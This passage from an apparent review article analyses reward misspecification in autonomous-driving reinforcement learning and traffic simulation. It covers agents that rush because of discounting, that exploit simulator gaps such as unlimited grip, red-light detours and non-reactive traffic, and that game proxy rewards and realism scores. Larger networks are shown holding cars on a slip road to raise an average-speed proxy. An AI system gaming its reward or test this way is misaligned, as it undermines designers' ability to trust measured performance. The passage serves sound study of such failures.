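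(1 − 2q) × 0.683 = 0.526,

which gives a q of about 0.115. Rushing therefore pays as long as it adds less than 11.5 percentage points of crash risk. If the crash comes halfway through the drive, its penalty shrinks less and the limit falls to 10.4 points.

The trained agents stayed far below this limit. Among recorded human traffic, the fast agents caused collisions in 2.1% of drives, and the slower ones, trained with 30 minutes of human data, in 0.7%. At these collision rates, the fast policy still earns about 26% more. A discount factor of 0.999 would lower the acceptable extra risk to 1.3 percentage points, which means that much of the incentive to drive fast comes from the discounting.

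Other self-play systems show a milder form of the same tendency. When Sisask and colleagues tested two policies on Waymo scenes, one drove 20% further than the recorded humans and the other drove 37% further. Gigaflow drove 7% further. Some designers now try to remove the incentive to drive fast. *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) divides the progress reward by speed and reduces the arrival reward if the car reaches its goal at the wrong speed or angle.

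### Simulators that are more forgiving than roads

A reward can also look sound until the agent exploits something in the simulator that would not work on a real road. In Sisask and colleagues' early experiments, cars took sharp bends at speeds that no real car could manage. The simulator had no limit on grip, so cars that took bends faster reached the next waypoint sooner. Sisask and colleagues added friction, so a car that enters a bend too fast now runs wide. The detour round the red-light line is a similar problem, and they suggest preventing it with a further penalty for driving through the junction while the light is red.

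Pedestrians in the Tartu simulation walk along fixed paths and never react to cars. In 64 test scenes with a pedestrian already on a crossing, the car stopped in 14%, drove across in front of the pedestrian in 15%, and passed behind in 71%. Passing behind is a safe way to save time if pedestrians never hesitate or turn back, as in training. Sisask and colleagues count it as yielding, but they did not test what happens when a pedestrian changes course.

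Recorded traffic is just as predictable, since a replayed car leaves the same gap every time. The best evidence on whether agents exploit this is indirect. Cornelisse and Vinitsky trained some agents among recorded cars and others among copies of themselves, with no penalty in either case for driving unlike a human. They tested both groups on 10,000 new scenes. The table shows how many cars collided.

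| Training traffic | Tested among recordings | Tested among copies |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings | 19.5% | 13.2% |
| Copies | 27.3% | 8.9% |

Each group did better than the other in the kind of traffic it had trained in. Cornelisse and colleagues later found the same pattern at much lower collision rates. Agents trained among recordings caused collisions in 0.2–0.3% of drives among recordings, but in 0.8–1.2% of drives among copies. The agents may have learned to rely on traffic that never reacts, or they may just have been unprepared for unfamiliar traffic. Collision rates can't distinguish between these explanations. A direct test would be to repeat a manoeuvre that works in the replay, but let the other cars react, and check whether it still works.

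Reactive traffic has its own weakness because other cars will brake to avoid a crash. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car coming from a side road with a stop line. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed the outcome only once. The reward had no term for stop lines, so the cars had learned a way to avoid each other that ignored priority and works as long as every car follows it. Sisask and colleagues list excessive reliance on other cars' cooperation among the likely reasons for their policies' weaker benchmark results.

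### Larger policies at a motorway merge

In the examples so far, designers came across a fault while trying to build a good driver. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built in faults deliberately to test whether more capable agents exploit them more. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated tasks, trained agents on each proxy, and scored the results by a true reward that the agents never received. Four of the proxies were for traffic.

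The best-known example concerns a slip road joining a motorway. A policy controls the acceleration of a few automated cars, while a standard model of human driving controls the rest. The true reward favours short journey times and gentle acceleration. The proxy replaces journey time with the average speed of all cars, which seems nearly equivalent.

Small networks let the automated cars merge, which slowed the motorway traffic slightly, while larger networks stopped them on the slip road. Stopping them can raise the proxy, average speed. Suppose that 19 cars are on the motorway and one is waiting to join. If it merges, all 20 travel at 25 m/s. If it stays put, the other 19 travel at 28 m/s and the average is 26.6 m/s, but the passenger in the waiting car never arrives.

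As the networks grew, the proxy reward jumped at a certain size and the true reward dropped sharply. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition and found it with four of their nine proxies, three of them in traffic. Someone who had tested only the smaller networks would have had little warning. Finer control over acceleration also lowered the true reward in traffic, while the proxy reward stayed about the same. In an Atari game, longer training eventually lowered the true reward too.

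The result does not show that better agents always hack more. Only five of the nine proxies led to a lower true reward, and a proxy that penalised acceleration too lightly in traffic did no damage. The motorway proxy was also unusually bad, the only one in the settings Pan and colleagues checked whose score correlated negatively with the true reward. Because the policy was rewarded for the average across all traffic, it could gain at the expense of a few cars. A car rewarded only for its own progress would have no reason to wait on the slip road.

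Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by measuring how much their actions differed from those of a small, trusted policy. For the motorway proxy, two of their three measures were barely better than chance, ranking a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one 53% and 55% of the time. The third did so 71% of the time.

More recent driving results don't settle whether capability makes hacking worse. Gigaflow's network has about ten times as many parameters as the Tartu ones and trained on what seems to be a similar red-light reward. On one set of CARLA routes, its rate of red-light violations was less than a hundredth of that of the Transformer, one of the two Tartu policies. This suggests that larger networks don't always find more loopholes, but Gigaflow also trained on CARLA's own maps, and most of the Transformer's violations came from a difference in rules rather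 than from driving round stop lines. A proper test would vary only the size of the network, as Pan and colleagues did.

### Stalling in a traffic generator

Simulated traffic can score well even when cars are standing still, as *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows. The researchers built a generative model that learns to reproduce recorded traffic, rather than training a policy by reinforcement learning. For each recorded road user, they calculated returns for safety, staying on the road, speed and acceleration, and gave the model these numbers as a description of driving style. Someone using the model can then ask for traffic with a higher return on one of the four.

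Despite its name, the speed return penalises speed, so slower traffic scores higher and a stationary car scores highest. Lu and colleagues measured how much the return rose when they asked for more of it, and also checked whether the traffic was still plausible. For this, they calculated the share of road users that had stalled, meaning that they moved less than 0.1 metres per step (about 1 m/s), and compared average speed with the recordings.

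| Version | Training steps | Rise in speed return | Stalled | Speed compared with recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40,000 | 51.3 | 75.9% | 61% |
| Later, hard thresholds | 200,000 | 9.5 | 65.4% | 94% |
| Main model | 200,000 | 8.15 | 65.1% | 94.7% |

Measured by return alone, the early version responds six times as strongly as the main model. The speed column shows how it does so. Lu and colleagues call this reward hacking and say that most road users in the early version stalled. They are right, but most also stall in the main model. About 63% are stationary there by default, presumably because the recordings contain many parked and waiting cars, and requesting slower traffic adds only 2.1 percentage points. With that request, the early version's stalled share is 76%, about 11 points above the main model's. The drop in average speed is the clearer sign of a problem.

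Lu and colleagues say their new way of labelling safety and road-keeping helps to fix the early version's failure. The older method labelled only road users within fixed distances of a hazard, whereas the new one gives every road user a label that fades with distance. But the later version with the old thresholds hardly stalls more than the main model, so longer training or other changes between the two older versions must account for most of the improvement. Here more training went with less exploitation, the reverse of what Pan and colleagues found in their Atari game. The two results are compatible because Lu and colleagues' model trains to match recordings rather than to raise a return.

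The main model has this problem too. When Lu and colleagues made the request for slower traffic five times as strong, the increase in stalling grew from 2.1 to 4.6 points and average speed fell to 89.1% of the recorded level. The user did request some slowing, but nothing in the return marks the point where cautious driving starts to obstruct traffic.

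## How human-likeness is turned into a reward, and how that reward is gamed

Agents that rush to their goals or drive round a stop line are exploiting rewards that contain nothing about how people drive. Designers can add human-likeness to the reward, but they have to measure it, and an agent can score better on each measure in use while driving less like a human.

A useful test for most of these measures is a junction that two cars reach at about the same time. Suppose that in recordings of such encounters, 60% of drivers go first and 40% yield. A policy that drives like these people should go first and yield in the same proportions.

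### Comfort and courtesy terms

The simplest approach is to penalise what most drivers avoid. A reward can subtract a small amount for jerk at every step. Another term can use *time headway*, the gap to the car in front divided by one's own speed, so a car 30 metres behind another at 15 m/s has a headway of two seconds. These terms can be calculated from the car's own motion and the position of the car ahead, without human data.

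The most complete definition of comfort that Abouelazm and colleagues found covers right of way, as well as acceleration and jerk both along the road and sideways. None of the rewards they reviewed includes all of these, and only one considers headway. The industry standard for comfort concerns vibrations that reach the passenger's spine, so it is of little use for planning a turn.

Human drivers keep jerk and headway within a typical range, but a jerk penalty only pushes jerk down, and the easiest way to reach zero is to stay parked. A reward for longer headway is also partly a reward for driving slowly. If the car in the example slows to 10 m/s while the gap stays at 30 metres, its headway rises to three seconds. A designer can stop the reward from growing once headway reaches two seconds, but then has to know how closely people follow each other in different kinds of traffic. At the junction,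 these terms give almost no guidance because a car can go or yield equally smoothly.

### Distance from the recorded path

With recordings, a designer can compare the agent with a particular driver. The *average displacement error* (ADE) is the mean distance between the simulated position x and the recorded position x* at the same moment:

ADE = (1/T) Σ |xₜ − x*ₜ|

*MinADE* is the lowest ADE among several simulations, usually 32, of the same scene. Lower values of both metrics are better, so the reward is the negative of the error.

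Suppose that human drivers go in 60% of scenes and yield in the rest, and that the paths for going and yielding lie ten metres apart on average. A policy that always goes disagrees with the recorded driver in 40% of scenes and has an average displacement error (ADE) of 4.0 metres. A policy that chooses at random, going 60% of the time as people do, disagrees in 48% of scenes and has an ADE of 4.8 metres. A reward for low ADE therefore favours the policy that always goes, even though it is less human-like.

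MinADE removes this penalty on variety, but it barely measures whether a policy chooses each behaviour as often as people do. With 32 attempts per scene, a policy that yields only 10% of the time will still yield at least once in 97% of scenes. Its minADE is about 0.14 metres, close to the zero that a policy matching people would score. Only the attempt closest to the human trajectory counts, so the others don't affect the score even if they end in a crash.

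ADE and minADE are more informative together. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) compared ways of fine-tuning a model that generates traffic. One reinforcement-learning method reduced ADE from 2.82 to 2.77 metres but raised minADE from 1.32 to 2.01. The cars were about as close to the recorded paths on average, but their 32 attempts had become too similar.

In *RLFTSim*, Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026) give another reason not to use path distance as a reward. Once a simulated car has left the recorded path, returning to it may be unrealistic, especially during a near-collision. When they fine-tuned a pretrained traffic model with minADE as the reward, minADE itself got slightly worse, rising from 1.302 to 1.320 metres with a standard error of about 0.004. The model was therefore not exploiting the reward. The signal was probably too poor to learn from.

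### Rewards inferred from demonstrations

*Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from human driving and looks for a reward that would explain it. In the maximum-entropy version, which *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies to driving, the designer chooses features f of a trajectory ζ, such as its average speed or jerk. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, θ·f(ζ), and the probability that a person chooses the trajectory is

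P(ζ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Σ exp(θ·f(ζ′)),

where the sum covers a limited set of generated alternatives. Training adjusts the weights θ to make the recorded trajectories as probable as possible. At each update, a weight moves by the difference between the feature's average in human driving and its average under the model. Apart from a small penalty on large weights, training therefore settles where the two averages agree.

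At the junction, the model fits the recordings if the reward for going is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher than the reward for yielding. Choosing at random according to the formula then reproduces the 60/40 split. But an agent trained to maximise the inferred reward goes every time, because going always has the higher reward. Training removes the yielding, which the formula treats as a random departure from the better option.

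The list of features is the other weak point. If it leaves out the distance to cyclists, the reward doesn't penalize the agent for passing them too closely. *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022) keeps the weighted sum of features because people can interpret it. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020), however, argues that there is no reason to expect drivers' preferences to fit such a small class of functions.

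### A discriminator as the judge

*Adversarial imitation* needs no list of features. A second network, the discriminator, learns from recorded and simulated examples to estimate the probability D that a situation and action came from a human driver. The policy trains by reinforcement learning to increase D. *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) used this method for driving and warned that the resulting reward may be quite different from what human drivers are trying to maximise.

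A later variant, *adversarial inverse reinforcement learning*, uses the reward

r = ln D − ln(1 − D).

This reward is zero when the discriminator gives the action a 50% chance of being human and −2.2 when it gives a 10% chance. Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025) explain in *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* that the average reward is negative because the discriminator is usually right. In their simulator a drive ends when the car collides or leaves the road, and agents often learn to end it as fast as possible. The reward is meant to make the agent drive like a person, but it gives the agent a reason to crash because crashing stops the penalties, as it would under any reward that penalises every step.

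*Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025) describes the same negative average. The usual remedy is to add a constant to the reward, and Konstantinidis and colleagues cite a driver model that added 5. They say the constant doesn't change which behaviour is best by the discriminator's measure, but where a crash ends the drive, it rewards the car for every step it survives, so it changes which policy has the highest return.

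A constant of 5 is not always enough, because the reward is still negative when D falls below 0.7%. A more accurate discriminator gives simulated driving lower rewards, which weakens the incentive to stay on the road. Konstantinidis and colleagues therefore recalculate the constant during training to keep the average reward at a chosen target. The designer still has to choose that target, which determines how much survival matters relative to realism.

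The original form of adversarial imitation has the opposite bias. The policy minimises ln(1 − D), which is equivalent to maximising a reward of −ln(1 − D). This reward is never negative, so an agent can collect more of it by making the drive last longer.

In traffic with many cars, a car can also get a low reward for driving well. *DecompGAIL* (2025) explains that this happens when the discriminator evaluates a car together with its neighbours. If two neighbours behave strangely towards each other, the whole scene looks simulated and the car's reward falls. The problem grows with the number of neighbours. *DecompGAIL* addresses it by scoring the car separately against the road and against each neighbour. Even with a single car, the discriminator keeps changing as it learns, and *Randomized Adversarial Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) points out that an unstable discriminator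 gives the policy inaccurate rewards.

### Why likelihood alone fails

A designer can avoid a changing judge by first fitting a model to human driving and then freezing it. This reference policy, π_ref, gives every action a probability, and the agent's reward is the logarithm of that probability:

r = ln π_ref(a).

At the junction, a policy that goes with probability q has an average reward of q ln 0.6 + (1 − q) ln 0.4. This is highest when q is 1, because ln 0.6 is larger than ln 0.4. The same holds for any number of actions, because a weighted average is greatest when all the weight is on the largest value. Maximising this reward therefore produces a policy that always takes the most common human action.

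The KL divergence avoids this, as expanding its definition shows:

D(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(a) ln π(a) − Σ π(a) ln π_ref(a) = −H(π) − E[ln π_ref(a)].

The policy's *entropy*, H(π), is zero if the policy always does the same thing and grows as its choices vary more. Minimising the divergence therefore means maximising likelihood and entropy together.

| Policy at the junction | Average log-likelihood | Entropy | KL divergence |
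|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes | −0.51 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Goes 80% of the time | −0.59 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Goes 60% of the time, as people do | −0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Always yields | −0.92 | 0 | 0.92 |

Going every time improves the log-likelihood by 0.16 over the human mixture but reduces entropy by 0.67. The entropy term therefore discourages going every time, but this protection is only partial because the agent also earns other rewards. If going earns more than yielding by an amount equal to the weight on the divergence, the best policy goes 80% of the time. If the difference is three times the weight, it goes 97% of the time. Yielding can become very rare as the difference grows, but it never disappears.

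The derivation also explains the discriminator's negative rewards. A perfect discriminator, trained on equal numbers of human and simulated examples, outputs h/(h + s), where h and s are the frequencies of an example in human and simulated driving. Its reward is then ln(h/s), and its average reward over the agent's own driving is minus the KL divergence between simulated and human driving. This average can't be positive, and it is zero only when simulated driving matches human driving. In principle, adversarial imitation therefore preserves the variety of human driving, which a plain likelihood reward does not.

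Rewarding likelihood creates another loophole, which appears only over a whole drive. In a stationary queue, people almost certainly stay still, so doing the same earns a reward close to zero. On an open road, the reference policy spreads its probability over many slightly different actions, and even the most common one might have a probability of only 0.2, which earns −1.6. The agent can therefore raise its return by getting into situations where people are predictable, for instance by stopping. A KL penalty gives no such incentive to a policy that matches people, because that policy's divergence from the reference is zero in every situation.

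### Likelihood and KL in training

Chang and colleagues compared the two signals in SPACeR, a self-play system that takes its reference policy from a large model of recorded traffic. They measured minADE and the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge (WOSAC) realism score, which is higher when simulated traffic more closely resembles recorded traffic.

| Training signal | Realism score | MinADE (metres) |
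|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.70 | 14.43 |
| Goal reward and likelihood | 0.69 | 21.05 |
| Goal reward and KL | 0.73 | 4.08 |
| KL and penalties for crashing or leaving the road | 0.74 | 4.73 |
| The same, with likelihood added | 0.74 | 4.68 |

With likelihood, minADE was 46% higher than with the task reward alone. The 0.01 drop in realism means little, because repeated runs of ordinary self-play varied by about that much, but their minADE varied by only 2.5 metres. Judging by the row labels, the two runs with a goal reward appear to have had no penalties for crashing or leaving the road. If so, those two runs give the clearest comparison, and in it KL did far better on both measures.

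The training curves match the derivation. Under likelihood alone, the log-likelihood of the agents' actions rose steadily while their entropy fell. Under KL, log-likelihood also rose but entropy stayed higher. Agents trained on likelihood became slightly more realistic when they always took their most probable action, but less realistic when they chose among their top five. KL improved realism in both cases. Adding likelihood to KL changed almost nothing, which makes sense because the divergence already contains it.

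Chang and colleagues attribute the poor result to the variety of human driving, in which many different actions can be right. That explains the loss of entropy, but it explains the 21-metre error less well, because an agent that always made the most common human choice should stay closer to the recorded paths than one trained without any human signal. Agents that stopped or slowed down to make their situation more predictable would fall this far behind, but the two numbers in each row aren't enough to tell whether they did.

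### How the realism score works

Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, designed the realism score to judge whole scenes of simulated traffic. A simulator receives one second of a recording and produces 32 versions of the next eight seconds. For each road user and each feature, such as speed, the evaluation puts the simulated values into a histogram. It then looks up the probability p of the value recorded at each step, and combines these probabilities into a likelihood:

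m = exp( (1/T) Σ ln pₜ )

The final score is a weighted average of these likelihoods over all features and scenes. The histogram pools all the time steps, so the score drops only a little if a simulated driver brakes a second later than the recorded one.

Pei, Shi and Shen (2025), in *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, list the weights for 2025:

| Feature | Weight |
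|---|---|
| Collision (yes or no) | 0.25 |
| Leaving the road (yes or no) | 0.25 |
| Distance to the nearest road user | 0.10 |
| Time to collision | 0.10 |
| Speed, acceleration, turning speed, turning acceleration | 0.05 each |
| Distance to the road edge | 0.05 |
| Running a red light (yes or no) | 0.05 |

In the 2023 version, collisions and road departures each counted twice as much as any other feature, so together they made up 36% of the total. They now make up half. According to Waymo's *Sim Agents*, the 2025 version added the red-light feature and measured time to collision only for vehicles. Waymo has also smoothed its estimates of speed and acceleration, and made its collision check more precise by treating road users as capsules instead of boxes.

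Even a perfect copy of the recordings scores well below 1. If a car spends half a drive at 5 m/s and the other half at 10 m/s, each speed has a probability of 0.5 in the pooled histogram, so an exact copy gets a speed likelihood of 0.5. In the 2023 version, copying the recordings scored 0.722 overall.

### What the realism score gets wrong

Cornelisse's blog post *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy* gives the most detailed criticism of the score, testing it on artificial cases. On scenes without recorded collisions or road departures, a copy of the recordings scored 0.820 and a random policy scored 0.454, so the usable range is much narrower than 0 to 1.

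Cornelisse then added collisions to the copy. One collision in each of the 32 versions lowered the score from 0.82 to 0.57, but a collision at every step of a single version barely changed it. The evaluation records only whether a road user collided in each version, so crashing in one version lowers the score by 0.25/32, or about 0.008, however many times that road user crashes in it.

The score also penalises valid alternatives to the recorded drive. In one example from Chang and colleagues, the recorded driver turned into a car park, while the simulated car drove straight on and received a low map score even though it never left the road. Montali and colleagues wanted to allow for different choices, but each scene has only one recording, and a different choice changes several features at once.

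Errors in the recordings do more damage. Sensor noise can make two cars that passed safely overlap in the data. A simulated car then gets a low collision-likelihood score if it avoids the collision and a high score if it repeats it. Chang and colleagues show the same effect for a recorded car that touched the road edge. Cornelisse checked 5,000 training scenes and found a collision in 4.2% of recorded trajectories and a road departure in 16.3%. The collisions are almost certainly labelling errors, since the recordings are of ordinary driving. Some of the departures may be real, such as when a driver crosses the kerb into a car park.

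To show the combined effect, Cornelisse scored a copy of human driving with every collision and departure removed. It got 0.72, which would rank 35th of 36 on the leaderboard, but that ranking probably exaggerates the problem. Given the error rates above and weights of 0.25, removing the errors should lower the score by only about 0.05. Adding that back gives about 0.77, which is still below the 0.786 of the best published models, although an exact copy should beat them all. The test scenes were therefore probably harder to score well on than the leaderboard's.

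The realism score has another fault in the way it averages over scenes. At the 60/40 junction, if a simulator goes in a share q of its 32 versions, a recorded driver who went has a likelihood of q and one who yielded has a likelihood of 1 − q. The average is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), so a simulator that always goes scores 0.60, while one that matches people scores 0.52. For a single either-or decision, the realism score therefore has the same flaw as the likelihood reward. Averaging the logarithms of the likelihoods over scenes would remove this flaw, because q = 0.6 would then score highest.

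Small variations within a drive, by contrast, raise the score. The likelihood drops sharply when a recorded speed falls in an almost empty part of the histogram, and spreading the 32 versions over nearby speeds makes this less likely. Montali and colleagues found that 32 different versions from one model scored 11% higher than 32 identical ones. Varying how a car carries out a decision raises the score more reliably than varying the decision itself.

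How much these faults matter depends on what the score is for. Montali and colleagues built it for simulated traffic, which should include distracted drivers and occasional crashes. A policy that will drive a car should not repeat human errors. Cornelisse proposes treating collisions and road departures as hard constraints, and measuring human-likeness separately through timing, yielding and the gaps that drivers accept.

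### Raising the score without better driving

Entrants in the first challenge raised their scores by searching for simulated futures without collisions or discarding those that had them. Montali and colleagues warn that this leaves out part of what happens in real traffic. It can also hide crashes caused by the self-driving car under test, making the car look safer than it is.

In *Do LLM Modules Generalize?*, generating more futures and filtering them for safety raised a model's realism score from 0.724 to 0.758. The rate of road departures fell from 15.3% to 5.2%. But the cars moved no more like human-driven ones than before, as the part of the score that measures speed, acceleration and turning went from 0.468 to 0.466.

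*Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) notes that the score also covers only a selected group of road users, mainly those the sensors tracked for long enough. Simulated road users outside this group can therefore behave oddly with little effect on the score, except where they affect a scored neighbour. To catch this, the paper adds measures of abnormal behaviour that cover every moving road user.

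Reinforcement learning can also use the score directly as a reward, but the score belongs to a group of simulated versions and not to any one of them. Ahmadi and colleagues solve this by leaving out one version at a time. If S₋ᵢ is the score without version i, that version's reward is

rᵢ = (1/N) Σⱼ S₋ⱼ − S₋ᵢ.

A version earns a positive reward when removing it would lower the score more than removing an average one. Fine-tuning on this reward raised realism from 0.7804 to 0.7830 but worsened minADE from 1.302 to 1.315 metres. Pei and colleagues rewarded each simulation with its score minus a threshold of 0.77, and added a KL penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. Cutting the penalty's weight to a tenth lowered realism from 0.7740 to 0.7732 and raised minADE from 1.422 to 1.439 metres.

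These changes are too small to establish that either model learned to game the score. The gain of 0.0026 is a third of the score a road user loses by colliding in one version out of 32. A higher minADE doesn't prove that driving got worse either, because minADE also penalises valid alternatives. Checking for gaming would require testing the fine-tuned traffic on a measure not used in training, such as whether its drivers accept the same gaps as people do. Ahmadi and colleagues acknowledge that the realism score is a proxy, and that top scores may be levelling off partly because of faults in the score.

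## Where safe driving and human-like driving conflict, and where they agree

The usual way to train a car to be both safe and human-like is to combine the two aims in one weighted objective. How well this works depends on the manoeuvre.

### One objective, one weight

Let r be the reward for safety and progress, and π_ref the reference policy, the model fitted to human driving. Training maximises

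J(π) = E[r(a)] − β D(π‖π_ref).

The weight β is the price of departing from human driving. For a single decision, the best policy has an exact formula. Writing out the divergence gives

J(π) = Σ π(a) [r(a) + β ln π_ref(a) − β ln π(a)].

Now define a new policy by multiplying each human probability by exp(r/β) and dividing by the total Z, so that the results add up to 1:

π*(a) = π_ref(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z.

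Taking logarithms shows that r(a) + β ln π_ref(a) equals β ln π*(a) + β ln Z. Substituting this into the objective leaves

J(π) = β ln Z − β D(π‖π*).

The first term is the same for every policy, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum.

With two options, the formula multiplies the human odds by exp(Δ/β), where Δ is the difference in reward. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. If both options have the same reward, the best policy chooses each one as often as people do.

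Over a whole drive, r(a) becomes the expected total of later rewards minus later penalties for deviating from human driving. The formula has the same form, but the totals are hard to calculate by hand, so the examples here use single decisions.

### A rolling stop and a cut-in

Suppose people roll through a certain stop sign 30% of the time, and the reward subtracts 1 for it. At another place, people cut in front of another car 5% of the time. This saves a few seconds, which adds 0.2 to the reward, and the designer has not thought to penalise cutting in.

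| β | Rolls through the stop | Cuts in |
|---|---|---|
| Very large (copies people) | 30% | 5% |
| 2 | 21% | 5.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 7.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.002% | 28% |
| 0.05 | practically never | 74% |

Lowering β from 0.5 to 0.1 nearly eliminates rolling stops, to about one in 51,000, but makes cutting in almost four times as common. A smaller β gives the reward more influence, so driving improves where the reward is right but gets worse where it is wrong. No value of β in the table produces a car that both stops reliably and cuts in as rarely as people do.

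This optimum applies when the trained policy comes first in the divergence, as it does for Chang and colleagues. With the human model first, as Cornelisse and colleagues have it, the optimum is

π(a) = β π_ref(a) / (μ − r(a)),

with μ chosen to make the probabilities add up to 1. At β = 0.5 the car rolls through 10.8% of stops and cuts in 7.9% of the time. At β = 0.1 it still rolls through 2.8% of stops, and it cuts in 55% of the time. This version charges a lot for making a human habit almost disappear, so some rolling stops survive. It charges less for making a rare human action common. (The weight that Cornelisse and colleagues use, 0.075, is not comparable with these values, because they add the penalty to PPO's training loss rather than to the reward.)

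### A larger penalty for the fault

The obvious fix is to leave β at 0.5 and raise the penalty for rolling through from 1 to 5. Since only the ratio of the penalty to β matters, rolling stops fall to the same 0.002%, while cutting in stays at 7.3%. This works well for faults that the designer can name and the simulator can detect.

Penalising one fault does not reduce others that the reward leaves out. Suppose that people follow too closely 10% of the time and that doing so adds 0.1 to the progress reward. The best policy then follows too closely 12% of the time at β = 0.5 and 23% at β = 0.1, whatever the penalty for rolling through stops.

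Crash penalties also discourage every manoeuvre that carries some risk. Suppose a car is waiting to pull out into a gap of a kind that people accept 60% of the time. Before any crash penalty, pulling out earns 0.2 more reward than waiting, and the half-trained car would crash on 2% of its attempts. With β at 0.5, a crash penalty of 1 gives a policy that pulls out 68% of the time. A penalty of 10 lowers this to 60%, a penalty of 50 to 23%, and a penalty of 100 to 4%. If every gap were a fresh choice, the car with a penalty of 100 would let about 25 go by before moving. The human anchor means it takes a larger penalty to keep the car parked, but a large enough one still does. Hard constraints remove the need to pick a penalty, but they have their own difficulties.

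### Why the two aims conflict

Recordings of human driving include illegal and careless driving, such as rolling stops. In 2022 Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars in the United States because its driver-assistance software could take them through all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles per hour (9 km/h) if it detected no moving traffic, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. According to the recall record of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US regulator, Tesla knew of no crashes caused by the feature and removed it with a software update. The recall shows that a regulator can find a common human habit unacceptable even without a known crash, though it is not evidence of what a learning system picks up, because engineers had programmed the behaviour. A policy that rolls through 5.5% of stops would do so less often than the people in the example, but a regulator could still object.

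Designers can reduce this conflict by choosing whom to imitate. Cornelisse and colleagues fitted their model of human driving only to the Waymo cars in the recordings, which were driven by experts. They left out the surrounding traffic, partly because they had no guarantee of how well the other drivers drove.

Recordings also contain very few emergencies. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) names this as a key obstacle to learning human-like collision avoidance from data. In the combined objective, it means that the anchor discourages evasive manoeuvres. Suppose that a model fitted to ordinary driving gives a hard swerve a probability of 0.01%, and that swerving avoids a crash with a penalty of 1. At β = 0.5 the best policy swerves only 0.07% of the time. At β = 0.1 it swerves 69% of the time, but at that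 setting it also cuts in far too often. Human drivers might well swerve in this situation. The model gives the swerve a low probability because its training data contain so few similar cases, but the anchor penalises it as if it were a manoeuvre people avoid.

A third source of conflict is that people don't maximise anything as they drive. Cornelisse and colleagues call this *satisficing*. A driver wants to arrive on time, and has little reason to go faster once that is assured. Their self-play agents rushed because the reward was discounted, so arriving sooner always earned more. The formula for π* suggests that this could be fixed by giving the same reward, with no discount, for any arrival before a deadline. A brisk drive and a relaxed one would then earn the same, and only the human model would determine the agent's speed.

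### Why they can also agree

Other road users have to predict what a car will do. In the driver model of Schumann and colleagues, the simulated driver predicts many possible paths for a nearby car. If it considers every physically possible path, it has to allow for any car in the next lane swerving across, and it takes evasive action for no reason. The model therefore weights the paths towards normal behaviour, such as staying in lane and giving way, until the other car visibly breaks the norm. If real drivers work in roughly this way, a self-driving car that follows local habits gives them more time to react when something goes wrong than one with habits of its own.

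Abrupt caution is a special case because it can cause a collision. For example, a car might be travelling at 15 m/s with another car 22.5 metres behind it, a headway of 1.5 seconds. The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the car in front slows at 3 m/s², the gap shrinks by less than seven metres. If it brakes at 8 m/s² for a hazard that isn't there, the driver behind would need a gap of about 27 metres to avoid a collision, and so hits the car in front at 7.5 m/s. Under most definitions of an at-fault collision, the driver behind would be at fault, so a designer who counts only at-fault collisions would miss the harm caused by the braking.

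Crash records from public roads put an upper limit on how many injury crashes caution could have caused in one large fleet. Waymo (2026) compared more than 220 million miles of its driverless operation, up to the end of March 2026, with human driving in the same areas. Its cars had 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury and 94% fewer with a serious or fatal one. Caution may have made some rear-end crashes more likely, and these totals can't show how many. But the comparison counts crashes regardless of fault, so any injury crashes of this kind are already among the 18 that Waymo's cars had for every 100 expected of human drivers. The figures come from the company that runs the cars, and they don't measure how closely those cars resemble human drivers.

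### Adding a safety reward to imitation

*Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) was the first large test of combining imitation with reinforcement learning on real driving data. It used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. Its objective is the usual return plus a weighted imitation term, the log-probability that the policy assigns to the recorded driver's actions. Apart from a constant, this term equals −KL(human ‖ policy), measured only in situations the recorded drivers encountered, so in other situations only the reward guides the car.

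The reward covers only safety. It is zero as long as the car stays at least a metre from other vehicles and at least a metre inside the road edge. It falls to −1 at contact with another vehicle, and to −2 at a metre or more beyond the edge. A car parked in a safe place would get the maximum reward, so only the imitation term rewards driving.

Lu and colleagues compared this combination with each of its parts and with a form of adversarial imitation. A separate model ranked segments by how likely a planner was to crash or nearly crash in them, and the table gives results for policies trained on the riskiest tenth. A segment counts as a failure if the vehicle collides or leaves the road.

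| Training | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all segments | Distance covered, relative to human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Adversarial imitation | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Safety reward only | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Imitation and safety reward | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

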